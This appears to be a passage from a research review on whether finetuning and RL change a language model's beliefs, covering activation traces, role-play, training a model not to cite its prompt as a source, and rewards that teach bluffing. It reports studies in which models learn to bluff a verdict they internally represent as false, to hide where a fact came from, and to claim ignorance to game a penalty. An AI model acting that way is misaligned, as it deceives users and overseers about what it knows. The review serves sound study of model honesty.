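Slocum and colleagues found that training a model on false facts biased its activations towards the subject of those facts, even on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) looked for such traces in 33 fine-tuned models built on 7 base models. For each fine-tuned model, the researchers ran the original and trained versions on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference in activations at a middle layer. They then translated this average difference into words, and also added it to the trained model's activations to see how its text changed.

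One model was trained only on lists of numbers, which other researchers had chosen because training on them makes a model favor cats. Its trace translated into words including "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". With the trace added, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by offering "a cozy cat coffee". Compared with an automated investigator that could only chat with the models, one with access to such traces was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

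Like salience, a trace doesn't show what the model believes about the subject. A trace containing "job" and "default" could appear whether the bank had trained its model to reject recent employees or to approve them. To separate the effect of the subject from that of the labels, the bank could train a second copy with the labels reversed. The average of the two traces would mostly reflect the subject, while half their difference would reflect the labels. Even the difference might represent only the word "no", so the bank would still have to ask the model about missed payments.

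The traces might also be a side effect of repetitive data. Removing them made the models worse on their training data but better on unrelated text, and mixing ordinary web text into the training mostly prevented them. The researchers regard the traces as a form of overfitting. A bank that trains a model on thousands of identical application forms would likely see a strong trace whether or not the model's beliefs had changed.

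### Saying what a character would say

A model can also learn to assert false things with little change in what it represents as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave models 15 historical characters, such as Charles Darwin. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that people of the time believed (for Darwin, that light travels through an invisible aether) and, on the same topics, 120 false statements that the character would have rejected. They scaled their truth probe so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and ordinary true ones averaged 1.

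After fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the character in 98 percent of replies. The table compares this with two other kinds of training. Character training used a written description of the character's worldview and the character's reflections on itself. The other kind used harmful data from a narrow domain, which can make a model misbehave far outside that domain, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

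| Training | Shift towards "true" | Stands by the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't fully comparable with the others. Its shift covers false statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities, while its two percentages appear to cover 13 categories of statement, including neutral ones. The difference between the first two rows is still informative because both concern the same historical beliefs. The answers in character were whole replies but changed the model's apparent beliefs very little, so writing longer answers is evidently not enough to make a model believe them.

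Taking on a character still had a subtle effect on the probe scores, lowering them more for false statements the character would have rejected than for those the character would have accepted. This happened for all 15 characters with both prompting and SFT, so even shallow role-play had some effect on how the model represented these statements. But after SFT, the false statements the character believed still scored only 0.43, and nearly all of that score was present before training. The probe apparently scores old scientific errors as about half true even before training, so comparing scores before and after training is better than relying on a single score.

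### Training a model not to mention its source

An RL reward can make a model seem to hold a belief more deeply than it does. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make a model treat any fact in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge. They trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about thousands of false facts, and put the fact each document assumed before it. They mainly measured the share of responses that acted on the fact without citing the prompt in either the answer or the chain of thought. On simple questions about new facts, this share rose from 9 percent in the original model to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after 10,000.

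On some questions the model still wrote things like "the provided facts state", so the researchers added a stage of GRPO that gave a response a reward of 1 if it acted on the fact and never mentioned the source, and 0 otherwise. The model then mentioned the source less often, even on new kinds of questions, and on some tests it came close to models trained separately on each fact. But the researchers warn that the high scores may not reflect deeper belief, because they had trained the model directly to do well on their own measure.

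The harder tests support that caution. When a question assumed the true fact, so the model had to contradict the user, RL made the model slightly less likely to maintain the false one. RL helped when the user pushed back over several turns, but the model still gave up the false fact more easily than models trained on a single fact. The reward for acting on the fact could also have taught the model to repeat itself.

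The model's internal activations gave some evidence that it really accepted the false facts. The researchers used a Jacobian lens, which estimates how an intermediate activation would affect the final output and translates it into words. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared much more often when the prompt contained a false fact. In the model trained on documents, false facts produced no more of these words than true ones did. This was already the case before RL, so it is not evidence that RL deepened the belief.

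An exact-match reward hides a model's reservations even more completely than this reward does. If the bank's model may output only "yes" or "no", it cannot add "according to the bank's records" or "although this seems unfair", so the absence of such remarks is not evidence that the model agrees with its answer. Testing for agreement requires asking the model again in a format that allows these remarks.

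### When a reward teaches bluffing

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) reports the closest known experiment to a belief test after short-answer RL. Its main task gives a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model some facts and rules and asks whether a certain conclusion follows. The model states its verdict first, then supports "derivable" with a proof or "underivable" with a list of everything that does follow. Responses could run to 768 tokens, so this wasn't one-token RL, but the model wrote nothing before the verdict, so it had to reach it in a single pass.

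The reward had a deliberate weakness. A valid proof earned 1, but answering "derivable" without one still earned $b = 0.6$. Answering "underivable" earned $r$ if the list was correct and nothing otherwise. This imitates tasks in which a grader can't check one of the verdicts. For example, a test can confirm that a program has a bug but not that it has none.

When the conclusion doesn't follow, the model can therefore bluff and earn $b$ for certain, or answer honestly and earn $r$ with probability $p$, its success rate at writing a correct list. In a group of $n$ responses that contains $k$ bluffs, the expected advantages are

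$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}(b - pr), \qquad A_{\text{honest}} = \frac{k}{n}(pr - b)$$

Training should favour honesty when $pr/b$ is above 1, meaning that an honest attempt is worth more on average ($pr$) than a bluff ($b$). The starting model had $p = 0.77$, so with $r = 0.621$ an honest attempt was worth 0.48 on average, less than the 0.6 for a bluff. In a group of eight with two bluffs, each bluff would have an expected advantage of 0.09 and each honest attempt one of −0.03.

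To find out whether the checking itself mattered, Bottman and Oblomkov also trained models under a lottery, which rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward as at the start. The table shows how often the models gave the honest verdict at the end of training. Before training, they gave it 99 percent of the time.

| pr/b at the start | With checking | With the lottery |
|---|---|---|
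| 0.80 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.93 | 35% and 76% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 68–85% | 0–1% |
| 1.07 | 94% and 96% | 87% |
| 3.00 | 100% | 100% |

Just below the threshold, checking gave the model a chance to recover. At a ratio of 0.95, its success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87 during training, so honesty began to earn more reward than bluffing before honest attempts disappeared. The lottery gave no reward for improvement, and every run below the threshold collapsed. Across seven combinations of task and starting model, including two models that looked for bugs in code, no run with a starting ratio above 1 collapsed. But most of the limits are based on only one or two runs, and they are wide for the code models, which collapsed at 0.95 and clearly survived only at 2.

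### A verdict that spreads to other questions

Runs just above the threshold became less honest before they recovered. "Derivable" is the right verdict on half of the questions, and rewarding it there also made it more likely on the other half. Bottman and Oblomkov show that honesty rises at a given step only if

$$\frac{\tilde p\, r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

where $\tilde p$ is the success rate on questions that still receive both verdicts, and $\kappa$ is the pull from questions where "derivable" is correct. They estimated from gradients how strongly training on one kind of question moved the verdict on the other. On this task, the effect was about as strong as within a single kind (a ratio of 1.03). At the start of RL, an update therefore shifted the model towards one verdict almost regardless of whether that verdict was true.

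In the code experiments, a model trained on a mixture at a ratio of 1.25 first stopped calling buggy programs buggy, then partly recovered. When the researchers trained it on buggy programs alone, it called every buggy program buggy within 20 steps. By step 30 it also called every *correct* program buggy, although it had recognised 80 percent of them as correct before RL. The training affected its answers well beyond the trained questions, but it did so by teaching a general preference for one word, not by improving the model's knowledge of programs. Wide effects on a model's answers are therefore poor evidence of a new belief unless the test includes questions on which the rewarded answer is wrong.

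A reward can also teach a model to claim ignorance. On school mathematics, Bottman and Oblomkov gave the model 1 point for a right answer, deducted $\lambda$ for a wrong one and gave nothing for "I don't know". The starting model was right 70 percent of the time, so answering should score worse on average than "I don't know" once $\lambda$ exceeds $0.701/0.299$, or about 2.3. When $\lambda$ was four times that threshold, the model said "I don't know" to at least 99 percent of new problems, including every one the starting model had solved in all eight attempts. It probably hadn't lost the ability to solve them, because its accuracy on the training problems it still answered had risen to at least 77 percent before it stopped answering.

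### What the bluffing models still represented

Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe to the starting model's activations at the last prompt token and applied it unchanged to the models after RL. In the ten models that had collapsed on the easier version of the logic task, the probe's AUC was between 0.92 and 0.99. The probe still separated conclusions that followed from those that didn't, even though the models answered "derivable" for nearly all of them.

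In the collapsed models, though, the probe's scores for underivable questions had risen. A score above 0 meant "derivable". Underivable questions averaged between −9 and −18 in models that stayed honest, but between +2 and +13 in the collapsed models, where derivable questions averaged between +22 and +27. With its original cutoff, the probe labelled 55 to 98 percent of the underivable questions in these models as derivable. The AUC stayed high because it depends only on the order of the scores.

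The researchers conclude that the collapsed models still represented the truth and had learned to bluff. The high AUC is good evidence that the models still contained the relevant information. The change in the scores is harder to interpret, because the probe was trained on activations from a model that nearly always answered correctly and was about to state its verdict. The probe may therefore have detected the upcoming verdict as well as the truth, and RL changed the verdict. Asking the same question in another form, or editing the activations along the probe's direction, would help separate these two signals.

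Of the three accounts, this result is closest to an answer mapping, because training changed the verdict much more than the information behind it. But the model works out for each prompt whether a conclusion follows from a list of rules. A standing belief about the world, such as whether recent employees often default, might respond differently to training.

A bank could create the same kind of reward by accident, because it never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Suppose it gave its model a reward of 1 for each repaid loan, 0 for each default and 0.7 for each rejection. Rejecting an applicant with a 60 percent chance of repaying would then bring a higher average reward than approving the loan. The model might learn to answer "no" while still internally estimating that repayment was more likely than default.

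### A direct test

Anyone who tests beliefs after direct-answer RL will have to allow for changes in the probe's direction. Nabi (2026) found in *Beyond Fixed Directions* that a model's activations still distinguished reasoning tasks from factual recall after GRPO, but the direction separating them had an average cosine of only about 0.45 with the original. Tsatsos found near-identical activations in RL checkpoints, which would suggest a much smaller change. Sturgeon and colleagues dealt with a similar rotation after emergent misalignment (a cosine of about 0.58) by fitting new probes and checking that the old ones led to the same conclusion.

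The choice between risky and safe options would be a good first experiment, because SFT already has a wide effect there and, if the model started without a preference, about half of its first attempts would receive an exact-match reward. One copy could learn by SFT and another by direct-answer RL until both chose the risky option equally often. Both copies would then be tested on how they describe themselves and other people, and a probe would be applied to statements about how risky things are. The SFT and RL updates on each question have the same average direction, so it would be surprising if the self-descriptions changed only after SFT. If they changed in both copies but the statements about the world stayed the same, short-answer RL would have changed the model's disposition without changing its beliefs about risk.
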